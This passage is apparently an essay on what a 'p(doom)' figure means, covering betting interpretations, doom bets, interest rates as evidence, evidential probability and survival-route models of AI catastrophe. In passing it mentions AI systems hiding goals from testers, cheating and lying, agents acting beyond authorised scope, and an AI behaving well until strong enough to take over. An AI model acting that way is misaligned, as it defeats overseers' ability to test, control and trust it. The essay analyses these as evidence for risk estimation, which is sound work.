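In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) measured belief by the odds a person would accept. He rejected the idea that a strong belief is a strong feeling, because we have hardly any feelings about the things we take most for granted. He thought a belief shows in what a person is prepared to do, so that someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run.

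De Finetti's version uses a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens. You name a price, and somebody else then decides whether you buy or sell the ticket at that price. If your price is too high, you may have to buy, and if it is too low, you may have to sell. The price you think fair either way is your credence, so 10 cents means 10%. De Finetti thought there were no other probabilities. He wrote that "probability does not exist", meaning outside people's minds, and he would have regarded Growiec and Prettner's "true p(doom)" as a superstition.

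Ramsey knew that money is a crude measure of value, since an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people love or hate gambling. He replaced it with whatever the person cares about. He started from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose that a woman prefers a holiday to a book, but doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails or the other way round. Her credence in heads must be 1/2. Ramsey then used such even gambles to measure how much she values different outcomes, and from those values he worked out her other credences. If she is indifferent between something she values at 10 and a gamble that gives her something she values at 100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, her credence in rain is 10%.

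In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped presenting his method of measuring degrees of belief as a description of human psychology and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. The method assumes that some propositions are ethically neutral. Some philosophers doubt that any are, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* rebuilds the method without that assumption.

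### A Dutch book in numbers

Ramsey and de Finetti used betting to explain why credences should obey the axioms of probability. Suppose a woman is 60% confident that someone will build superintelligence by 2035 and 50% confident that nobody will. She considers $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if someone builds it, and $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if nobody does. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $110 and gets back $100 whatever happens. She is open to this sure loss because her credences add up to more than 100%, which violates the axioms.

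| | Someone builds it | Nobody builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two tickets | −$110 | −$110 |
| Payout of the first ticket | $100 | $0 |
| Payout of the second ticket | $0 | $100 |
| Result | −$10 | −$10 |

She loses $10 whatever happens. If her prices were $40 and $50, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for $90, and she would owe $100 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. She could avoid losing money by refusing to bet, but her prices would still be inconsistent, because the two tickets together are certain to pay $100 and she values them at $110 or $90.

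If her prices add up to $100, no combination of these tickets can guarantee a loss. Suppose the prices are $60 and $40, and she holds *a* tickets of the first kind and *b* of the second, with negative numbers for tickets she has sold. She gains 40(*a* − *b*) dollars if someone builds superintelligence and −60(*a* − *b*) if nobody does. Whenever one of these is negative, the other is positive, so she cannot lose in both cases. The same holds for prices of $1 and $99, or $99 and $1.

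Coherence therefore restricts how a person's credences fit together, but permits almost any credence in a single claim. The founder of 15.ai, who puts the probability under 1%, and Soares, who puts it over 50%, can both be coherent. De Finetti accepted this, and his later argument from penalties for inaccurate forecasts doesn't change it. Anyone who calls either of them unreasonable has to appeal to the evidence.

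### Why nobody can bet on extinction

No one could collect on a ticket that pays $100 if AI kills everyone by 2050. Soares would pay nothing for it, and so would someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Either of them could safely sell it, since the seller keeps the price and never has to pay out. If a credence is just a betting price, both have a credence of zero in extinction, which is plainly wrong about Soares. The problem is less severe for a permanent loss of human control, because people might still be alive and using money, though it is hard to guess what the money would buy or who would enforce the bet.

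Extinction is an extreme case of something that affects all bets. A price depends on how likely an outcome is and also on how much money is worth in that outcome. Let *p* be your credence in an event, *a* the worth to you of an extra dollar if it happens, and *b* the worth of an extra dollar if it doesn't. Compared with a certain dollar, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is worth

*q* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

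If a dollar is worth the same to the buyer whether or not the event happens, *q* equals *p*. Suppose a homeowner gives a 1% probability to a fire and would value money twice as much after one. Then *q* is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99), or about 2%, and the homeowner would pay up to nearly $2 for $100 of cover. Economists call *q* the risk-neutral probability, because it is the credence you would infer from the price if you wrongly assumed that the buyer values money equally in every outcome. A dollar is worth nothing to the buyer after extinction, so *q* is zero whether *p* is 1% or 90%.

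The prices of ordinary investments have the same defect. Suppose people can pay today for a share or a gold coin to be delivered in 2040. If all buyers came to believe there was a 50% chance that nobody would be alive by then, both prices would halve, and the share would still cost as many coins as before. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that, in general, the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors believe about the outcomes in which money still matters. They add that abundance so great that nobody needs money would have the same effect as extinction.

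The risk of extinction can still affect the price of money later compared with money now. A bet on extinction has to be a loan, because a pessimist can use the money only before any catastrophe.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky loan

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers fears of AI doom fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, the world hasn't ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their own control. He said he would have given the same odds on the world ending for any reason.

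The following calculation gives the credence at which such a loan breaks even. The borrower receives X now and repays Y after T years if the world survives. Suppose that, if survival were certain, the borrower would value a dollar now the same as (1 + r)^T dollars at the end, where r is a yearly return above inflation. The debt then has a present cost of Y / (1 + r)^T, multiplied by the probability 1 − p that the borrower has to pay it. The loan breaks even when

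X = (1 − p) × Y / (1 + r)^T, so that p = 1 − (X/Y)(1 + r)^T.

The loan benefits both a borrower with a higher credence in doom and a lender with a lower one. In the 2017 bet, the amount lent was half the amount to be repaid (X/Y = 0.5), and the term was 13 years (T = 13).

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a similar bet, accepted in 2026 by Greg Colbourn, who also expects AI to end the world. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives past the same deadline. The figures below are slightly too low because they assume exactly four years remained, when the actual time was shorter.

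| Yearly return above inflation | Break-even p(doom), 2017 bet | Break-even p(doom), 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |

The 2017 bet reveals little about belief in extinction because its break-even probability could be 6% or 35%, depending on the real interest rate, which has nothing to do with AI. At about 5.5%, money doubles in 13 years and the break-even probability falls to zero. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The 2026 bet is better evidence of belief because it leaves less time for interest to accumulate, although $250 is a small sum for most people who would make such a bet.

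The lender also has to consider whether the borrower will pay. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would forget, go bankrupt or refuse, his break-even probability of extinction at a 2% return would drop from 35% to 19%. One reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement thought the most important factor was how likely the parties were to remember to settle. Collateral would reduce the risk of nonpayment, but a pessimist couldn't spend that money before the extinction they expect.

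The formula has a more serious problem. In a comment on the announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. Suppose a pessimist has $100 in savings that earn 2% above inflation. Spending the savings now means giving up $129 in 2030, if people are still around. Caplan's loan also provides $100 now, but costs $200 in 2030 under the same condition. However likely doom is, the savings are a cheaper source of money than Caplan's loan, and so is any bank loan at under 5.5%. As a way of getting money, his offer makes sense only to someone who has run out of cheaper sources.

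Yudkowsky had other reasons for betting. In 2016 he had lost bets of several thousand dollars on the AI program AlphaGo and on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning, so he proposed, half in jest, to use Caplan's luck to save the world. In a comment he said the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability, though he admitted that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

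Caplan complains that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. At most estimates of the risk, doing so would be odd. Suppose someone would otherwise accept a 2% real interest rate. If they believe Hubinger's 10% chance of doom within ten years, the fair rate on a ten-year loan is about 3.1% a year, since 1.02¹⁰ / 0.9 is about 1.35, or 1.031¹⁰. That is a reason to save slightly less. At Soares's 50%, the fair rate is about 9.3%, and Caplan's complaint is stronger. But someone with a 50% credence in doom still has an even chance of having to repay the debts, and may care more about preventing the catastrophe than about spending money before it.

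### Interest rates as evidence

If investors in general feared extinction, they would want to save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that we can therefore infer the market's beliefs about AI from real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. These should be high if people expect AI either to kill them or to make them rich, since either way they have little reason to save. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either advanced AI was far off or investors were badly mistaken.

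The academic version, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, starts from the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the same Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to shift consumption between years. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ. If ρ is 1%, growth is 1% and σ is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the interest rate would be 31%.

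The same rule gives a rough estimate of how a p(doom) would affect interest rates. A 50% probability of extinction within ten years, with no danger afterwards, adds about 2.3 points a year to a 30-year rate. Hubinger's 10% adds about 0.35 points. In a Mercatus Center interview from 31 March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%. He said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what the expectations common in San Francisco would imply. Assuming a normal rate of 2%, the rate should be above 4% if investors shared Soares's estimate, so they probably don't. But the extra 0.75 points in the actual rate could equally reflect a 20% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years, or something unrelated to AI. Interest rates can be evidence against the highest estimates,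 but they can't distinguish a p(doom) of 1% from one of 15%.

Chow and colleagues' direct evidence is about growth. Using surveys from 89 countries and the yields of inflation-linked bonds, they found that higher expected growth goes with higher real interest rates. Their claim about extinction rests mainly on theory and on older research into how the risk of death affects saving. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a revised version from June 2026 keeps the central argument. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* adds that the revised paper predicts a large effect on interest rates but an ambiguous one on how much more shares earn than safe bonds, because misaligned AI could destroy the value of shares.

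One complication is uncertainty, which makes people save in case things go badly. In a common version of the model, the rate becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²),

where Var is the variance of growth. Suppose ρ is 1% and σ is 1. If expected growth rises from 2% to 5%, but investors now think that growth could easily be 25 points higher or lower, the subtraction is about 3.1 points, and the interest rate stays at roughly 3%. This is the risk-neutral weighting again, since a dollar is worth more in poor outcomes and those outcomes therefore count for more in the price. The same extra saving could also hide a fear of extinction.

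Caleb Maresca makes a more far-reaching objection, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. People who buy safe bonds may not own the shares that benefit from AI and may fear for their wages, so they save more. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. A Blockworks newsletter explains that, in that paper, people race to own a share of the AI economy before human labour loses its value, which pushes rates up.

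Growth may also fail to raise interest rates if it consists of new products. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) contains a related objection, that economic growth isn't one thing. If AI keeps inventing things people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become, so they still have a reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

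The best evidence on how investors have reacted to AI doesn't show rising fear. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields, the yearly returns on the bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases at which Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier. Around the other 13, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

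In a simple model, each release may have lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points, or the yearly probability they gave to an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts. The second explanation adds up to 2.9 points over the 30 releases. It's hard to believe that investors started with a yearly probability at least that high, which amounts to about a one-in-four chance per decade, and then grew calmer as AI improved. This explanation also can't fully account for the falls, because the prices of ordinary bonds rose relative to those of inflation-protected bonds with the same maturity, and a change in the probability of extinction would not have changed that ratio. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI makes the US government more likely to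 repay its debts. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but their data can't establish what investors think it will do.

Traders also have little to gain from correcting a price that implies too low a probability of extinction. A trader who expects everyone to die in 2040 can bet on rising interest rates, but the bet pays only if other investors become frightened well before then. If they stay calm until the end, the trader loses money even though the prediction was correct.

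### Credences without money

One response is to keep Ramsey's idea but use imaginary bets that don't have this flaw. Suppose a being who knows the future offers you a choice between a good dinner tonight if AI is going to kill everyone by 2050 and a good dinner tonight if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The dinner is worth about the same to you in either case, so if you are indifferent between the two offers when 10% of the balls are red, your credence in extinction is 10%. Nobody can actually make this offer, so we learn only what you say you would choose, but imagining it at least makes the question precise.

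Another approach compares two ways of facing the same catastrophe. Imagine that humanity could have advanced AI with all its dangers, or the same AI made perfectly safe on condition that it first draws a ball from an urn and dies out if the ball is red. Let *p* be your credence that the dangerous AI kills everyone and *q* the share of red balls. If survival is worth S to you and extinction is worth E, the options are worth

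*p*E + (1 − *p*)S and *q*E + (1 − *q*)S,

and they are equal only when *p* = *q*. You don't need to know how bad extinction is, because the same loss appears on both sides. Choices that people really make lack this advantage. If someone pays $1,000 towards AI safety research, the payment depends on how likely they think extinction is, how bad they think it would be and how much good they expect the money to do. A person may also refuse the urn because deliberately gambling with humanity seems worse than stumbling into danger, and their choice would then overstate their credence in AI catastrophe.

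People can also bet on events that should come before a catastrophe, while money still has a use. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes such a bet with Karnofsky, a philanthropist who suspects that AI will transform the economy but doesn't know whether for good or ill. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan agrees that at least one of several conditions, such as a fourfold rise in inflation-adjusted world output, plausibly held in some year by the end of 2044. Bets like this can establish a credence in rapid change, but a p(doom) also requires the probability of catastrophe given rapid change, which is usually what people disagree about. Two people who both think rapid change 30% likely can't bet against each other on the economy, even if one gives catastrophe a 2% probability in that case and the other 60%. Their resulting estimates are 0.6% and 18%, before they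 allow for catastrophe without such change.

A reader of Caplan's 2017 post had made a bet in 2008 that comes closer to the disagreement. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates misaligned superintelligence and the world is *not* destroyed. The winner can collect because the bet pays only if people survive. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he gives this outcome a probability below 1%. He might do so because he expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone or because he doubts that anyone will build it, so separating these reasons would require a second bet on whether anyone builds it. Even then, money might be worth much less in a world that had survived superintelligence, which would lower the price of the first bet for reasons other than fear of extinction.

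In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reject the definition of credence in terms of preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain in front of him is Everest but has no preferences at all. He would neither accept nor refuse any bet, so the definition implies that he has no credences. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating credence as a basic concept that we understand through its links with evidence, action and other beliefs, without reducing it to any of them. On this view, betting is a sign of belief, much as a thermometer reading is a sign of temperature, and a person can have a credence about extinction even though bets can't measure it.

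The degree-of-belief view is the more plausible account of what Soares and Hubinger mean, since neither was offering to trade. But if credence is basic, the view doesn't by itself explain what makes Hubinger's credence 10% rather than 15%, and "that is how confident he is" is a poor answer. Comparisons with an urn help because they tie the number to choices without requiring anyone to collect a payout. If someone claims a 10% credence but would rather face the dangers of AI than a draw with a 5% chance of extinction, and has no objection to the draw itself, their credence isn't 10%.

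## The evidential view: how far the evidence supports catastrophe

Comparisons with an urn can show how confident Soares or Hubinger is, but not how confident they should be. On the evidential view, the probability of AI catastrophe is the degree to which a body of evidence supports the claim that one will happen, regardless of what anyone believes. A person can sincerely hold a p(doom) that is consistent with all their other credences and still be mistaken, because their evidence supports a different figure.

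### Keynes's relation between evidence and conclusion

The economist John Maynard Keynes defended this view in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He observed that premises sometimes prove a conclusion and sometimes only partly support it, and he thought logic covers both cases. Once we fix what someone knows, he wrote, what is probable for them "is independent of our opinion". When we say that Darwin gave good grounds for natural selection, we don't just mean that we feel inclined to agree with him.

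Keynes argued that a claim is probable only in relation to some evidence, just as a place is distant only from somewhere else. "The probability of AI catastrophe is 10%" therefore leaves out the evidence it depends on, as "three miles away" leaves out the starting point. New evidence can change the probability without showing that an earlier estimate was wrong. Christiano's 10–20% of early 2023 could have been exactly what the evidence supported then, even if today's evidence supports 50% or 1%.

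Keynes didn't limit probability to cases that suit calculation, so on his view the evidence might support catastrophe to a degree that no exact number expresses. Ramsey had a more basic doubt about the theory, which he described as implying that anyone who held a different degree of belief in similar circumstances would be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), he replied that he couldn't perceive the supposed relations between evidence and hypothesis, and that other people disagreed about them.

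### Carnap's attempt to calculate it

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to answer that kind of doubt by calculating the relation from the structure of a simple language. The encyclopedia's example has three objects and one property, which here can be three AI systems and the property of hiding a goal from testers. There are eight complete descriptions of the three systems. Carnap grouped them by how many systems have the property, gave each of the four groups the same weight, and divided that weight equally among the descriptions in the group.

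| Systems that hide a goal | Number of descriptions | Weight of each description |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1/4 |
| Two | 3 | 1/12 |
| One | 3 | 1/12 |
| None | 1 | 1/4 |

Before anyone examines a system, the probability that the third one hides a goal is 1/2. If the first turns out to hide one, that probability rises to (1/4 + 1/12) / (1/2) = 2/3. Giving each of the eight descriptions a weight of 1/8 would seem just as natural, but the probability for the third system would then stay at 1/2 whatever the first one was like, so nobody could learn about one system by examining the others.

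Many other weightings also allow learning. Carnap later accepted a whole family of them, in which the probability that the next case is of kind *j* is

(*s*ⱼ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ),

where *s* is the number of cases so far, *s*ⱼ the number of kind *j*, *k* the number of kinds, and λ a positive number that fixes how slowly the evidence takes effect. Suppose we sort AI systems into safe, flawed and dangerous, and the first ten include no dangerous one. The probability that the next is dangerous is about 1% if λ is 0.3, 8% if λ is 3, and 25% if λ is 30. Logic doesn't tell us which λ to use. The results also depend on the language, so a new scientific term can change how well the same evidence supports an old hypothesis.

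### Williamson's evidential probability

The philosopher Timothy Williamson keeps the idea that evidence supports claims to an objective degree, but doesn't think we can calculate that degree by logic. He starts from a probability distribution that measures, roughly, how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. A claim's evidential probability for a person is its probability in that distribution, given everything the person knows. Williamson's *E = K, but what about R?* defends the view that a person's evidence is simply what they know.

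His example is a Holocaust denier, who can satisfy any standard that depends only on his own state of mind if he is consistent and blinkered enough. The denier's claim is still improbable on the evidence he has. A very low or very high p(doom) could likewise be coherent but unsupported by the holder's evidence. Two people who know different things can also give different probabilities without either being wrong. Hubinger presumably knows facts about Anthropic's models that the founder of 15.ai doesn't.

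On this view, evidence can mislead. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman for a crime, her guilt really is probable given what the detectives know. So 1% could be the right figure for AI catastrophe given the present evidence, even if one happens.

It can also be hard to know what one's own evidence supports. Williamson imagines a number drawn at random from 1 to 100. According to one reliable report, it is either 50 or an odd number below 50. According to another, it is either 50 or an odd number above 50. Each report alone makes the number odd with probability 25/26, but together they imply that it is 50, which is even. Similarly, two arguments that each seem to make AI catastrophe likely don't have to make it more likely when combined, and the mistake of assuming that they do would be much harder to spot with real evidence.

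Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, distinguishes two kinds of evidential support that people confuse. Evidence gives a claim incremental support if it raises the claim's probability, while overall support depends on how probable the claim is given everything known. In the earlier example, finding a model that hid its behaviour from testers raised a p(doom) of 1% to about 2%. The finding gave catastrophe incremental support, but catastrophe was still very unlikely given the total evidence.

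Williamson declines to give a procedure for finding evidential probabilities, because he thinks a vague but powerful concept can be worth using before anyone can define it. That is a fair point about science in general, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, since the answer depends almost entirely on how plausible catastrophe was before we consider the evidence.

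### Indifference and the 50% answer

One old method of choosing the starting point is the principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. Alexander remarks, in the Astral Codex Ten post defending probabilities for one-off events, that zero knowledge would mean a probability of 50%. The principle gives that answer only if we list two possibilities.

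| Possibilities, treated as equally likely | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 |
| Nobody builds superintelligence; someone builds it and people keep control; catastrophe | 1/3 |
| Catastrophe; nine different ways of avoiding it, such as a treaty or a technical barrier | 1/10 |

Splitting catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control, then giving these and survival equal probability, makes the probability of catastrophe 2/3. Ignorance also cannot mean assigning 50% to every claim. A person who knew nothing would then assign 50% to catastrophe in each of the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s, which adds up to 150%.

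The same trouble affects quantities. In a standard example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Indifference about the length of the side gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is under six inches, indifference about the area of a face gives 1/4, and indifference about volume gives 1/8. A forecaster would face the same problem if they knew only that superintelligence will need between 1 and 100 times as much computation as today's models. If every multiple in that range is equally likely, there is a 9% probability that ten times is enough. If ranges that span the same ratio are equally likely, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100, the probability is 50%.

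The principle of indifference works well when a prize is behind one of three doors, because the doors are alike in every relevant way. A treaty, a technical barrier and the death of everyone are not alike in this way. *On Having No Clue* points out that defending a particular list of possibilities as the reasonable one tends to be circular, since the list seems reasonable only to someone who already thinks its items are equally likely. Alexander's own figure of 20% doesn't come from the principle.

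### Four routes to survival

Another approach is to split the question into parts and consider the arguments about each. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI, and raise difficulties for each:

- **Technical plateau.** Extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build. Progress has been fast, though, and millions of merely human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons could be dangerous too.
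- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. There is no consensus on the danger, and each developer fears that rivals will carry on. An accident might change that, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships.
- **Alignment.** Powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us. But they would compete with people for scarce resources, and if one system simply left us alone, companies would go on to build others that they could put to work.
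- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. This would have to go on working for thousands of years, over which small risks add up.

Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. Its probability is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails if the first has, and so on for the third and fourth. Cappelen and colleagues work through several sets of figures.

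| | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

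Each success rate is conditional on the earlier routes having failed. The pessimist, for example, gives each failure a probability of 0.9, so the probability that all four routes fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who gives each route a 5% to 25% chance of success gets a probability between 32% and 81% (the paper misstates the lower end as 24%).

Cappelen and colleagues don't choose one row, but they conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable given the difficulties. They argue that anyone who gives a lower figure has to be very confident. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, then a risk of 5% or less requires alignment and oversight to have at least a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. They define doom as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting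 thousands of years, or a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. Their figure covers a few thousand years, so it isn't comparable with Hubinger's, which covers one decade.

The arguments constrain the probability of catastrophe but don't determine it. Someone who denies the risk has to say which route to avoiding catastrophe will work and why. Cappelen and colleagues present serious difficulties for every route, but no rule converts those difficulties into a probability such as 10% or 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

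The result also depends on how many routes are on the list, which is the same problem that indifference has. Cappelen and colleagues allow that there may be other survival stories but see no reason why adding them would vindicate the strong optimist. However, a fifth route with a 50% chance would cut the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%, below their 5%. Growiec and Prettner's formula gave 19% with every probability set to 50%, because they divide the question differently.

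### Dependence between the routes

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the probabilities of avoiding several different disasters can't generally be multiplied, because the disasters may overlap or share causes. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by making each probability conditional on the earlier routes to survival failing, so the probabilities can be multiplied however closely the routes are connected. The result may still be wrong if someone forgets that condition when estimating the probabilities.

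They say the difficulties facing the four routes are structurally independent, but later concede that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. If AI systems are in conflict with us over resources, they are harder both to align and to control. If oversight would work half the time in general, but only 20% of the time on a system that has already turned out misaligned, the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 10%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the problem of safeguards that fail together, comparing seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail.

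Success on one route can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, a ban might have saved everyone else. They conclude that safety researchers should also plan how to use accidents to win a ban, though they don't claim that any particular accident is worth allowing.

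### The argument that evidence can't settle the number

A 2026 LessWrong post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, gives a more general reason to doubt that the evidence supports any particular p(doom). It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give nearly the same figure on the available evidence. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it contrasts AI with asteroids, because observations of asteroids' orbits would bring any starting estimates together.

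According to the post, the evidence about AI so far fits safe and unsafe hypotheses equally well. The likelihood ratio, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds, therefore stays close to 1, and the answer depends almost entirely on the prior, or starting probability. Two people who started at 10% and 90% would stay near those figures.

According to the post, a person's prior comes from their framework, which it compares to a programming language. A common rule gives higher priors to hypotheses that take less code to write, but a hypothesis that is short in one language can be long in another. In the post's example, Yudkowsky's concepts make disaster through misaligned AI easy to describe, while the concepts of Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery, make other futures easy to describe. The example illustrates a difference in frameworks and doesn't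 report either man's calculations. The length of the shortest program that translates one language into the other limits the gap between two frameworks. Each extra bit in that program can at most double the gap in the odds, so the limit is loose for very different frameworks.

It is also hard to count how many simulated futures end in a "permanent loss of potential", because a program has to classify each one after a finite time, and no finite record can show that humanity will never recover. Any such program will misclassify some futures, and two people may correct the errors differently. This matters for forecasts of a permanent loss of control, but much less for a forecast with a deadline, such as Hubinger's, since a program can check whether anyone is alive in 2036.

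### Whether the likelihood ratio really stays near 1

The post's mathematical argument depends on the premise that the evidence doesn't discriminate between hypotheses. The post's claim that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged is too strong. If an unsafe hypothesis gives a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the probability of getting through a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000, so survival would all but refute it. The premise holds only for hypotheses on which nothing goes wrong until some threshold that we haven't reached, for example because an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

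According to one reply to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, everyday knowledge of algorithms, economics and geopolitics is evidence about AI catastrophe, in addition to whether catastrophes have occurred.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 seems to help somewhat in judging whether alignment is hard or easy. Suppose the cheating and lying that worried Leike in early 2025 was 80% likely if alignment is hard and 40% likely if it is easy. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a 10% credence that alignment is hard rises to 18%. If the later improvement of Anthropic's models on its alignment tests was half as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy, the credence falls back to 10%. The two observations cancel out in this example, but each is informative, and a third could change the credence again.

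Unauthorised actions by agents, such as breaking into a computer system that nobody told them to touch, are harder to interpret. People who think alignment is hard expected such behaviour, while those who think it is easy may blame a badly configured test or a vague instruction. Investigators can check those explanations, and if the explanations repeatedly fail, the likelihood ratio moves away from 1. But the ratio will stay near 1 for anyone who thinks present agents provide no evidence about superintelligence.

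The post's best point is its reply to this, which is that the same event can raise one person's estimate of the risk and lower another's. If a new model finds a large number of unknown security flaws, one person concludes that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and another that governments will finally act. We can quantify the disagreement with Cappelen and colleagues' model. Suppose two moderate optimists learn that an agent has broken out of its authorised scope, and both lower alignment's chance of success from 50% to 30%. The first thinks the incident doesn't affect the chance of a ban, so her estimate of the risk rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 8.75%. The second thinks it raises the chance of a ban from 50% to 70%, so his estimate falls to 5.25%.

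Yet they now disagree about whether incidents lead governments to restrict AI, and they can watch whether this happens. The post similarly recommends that rivals agree in advance on observable events that must come before a catastrophe, and on whether each would raise or lower the risk. Its title claim therefore seems to describe how people currently argue about AI more than a permanent feature of unprecedented events.

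### Whether one body of evidence allows several credences

Suppose Soares and the founder of 15.ai shared all their evidence and were forecasting the same event, but gave different probabilities. Uniqueness is the claim that this evidence would support exactly one credence, so at least one of them would be mistaken. Permissivism is the claim that rational people with the same evidence can have different credences.

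The loosest permissivism requires only that people obey the probability axioms and update on new evidence by the rules. It permits a person to be certain of "this sentence ruling the universe", in the encyclopedia's example, and it does not count a consistent Holocaust denier as irrational. Few people would accept that about history, and there is no obvious reason to accept it about AI. But strict uniqueness requires a single correct prior. Keynes thought we could perceive the relation it expresses, Carnap ended up with infinitely many candidates, and Williamson doesn't tell us how to identify the right one.

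A moderate permissivism, on which the evidence can rule out some credences without selecting one from the rest, is easier to believe. For example, Cappelen and colleagues' case against the strong optimist gives a reason to reject 0.01% but no reason to choose between 6% and 22%. On this view, a p(doom) can be unreasonable, but two people whose estimates differ by a factor of three may both be reasonable.

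The dispute affects what people should do when they disagree. Someone who accepts uniqueness, and learns that an equally careful person with the same evidence has a much higher p(doom), has to conclude that one of them has misjudged the evidence, and can't assume it was the other person. A permissivist can keep their original figure, but then has to explain why a government should act on it when the same evidence would have justified a different one.

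## What a stated number reports, and whether it should be a range

Whether Soares and the founder of 15.ai really disagree depends on what people are doing when they state a p(doom). Someone who says "my p(doom) is 10%" could be describing their state of mind, expressing a degree of belief without describing it, making a claim about the evidence, or showing which side they are on.

### Describing, expressing and claiming

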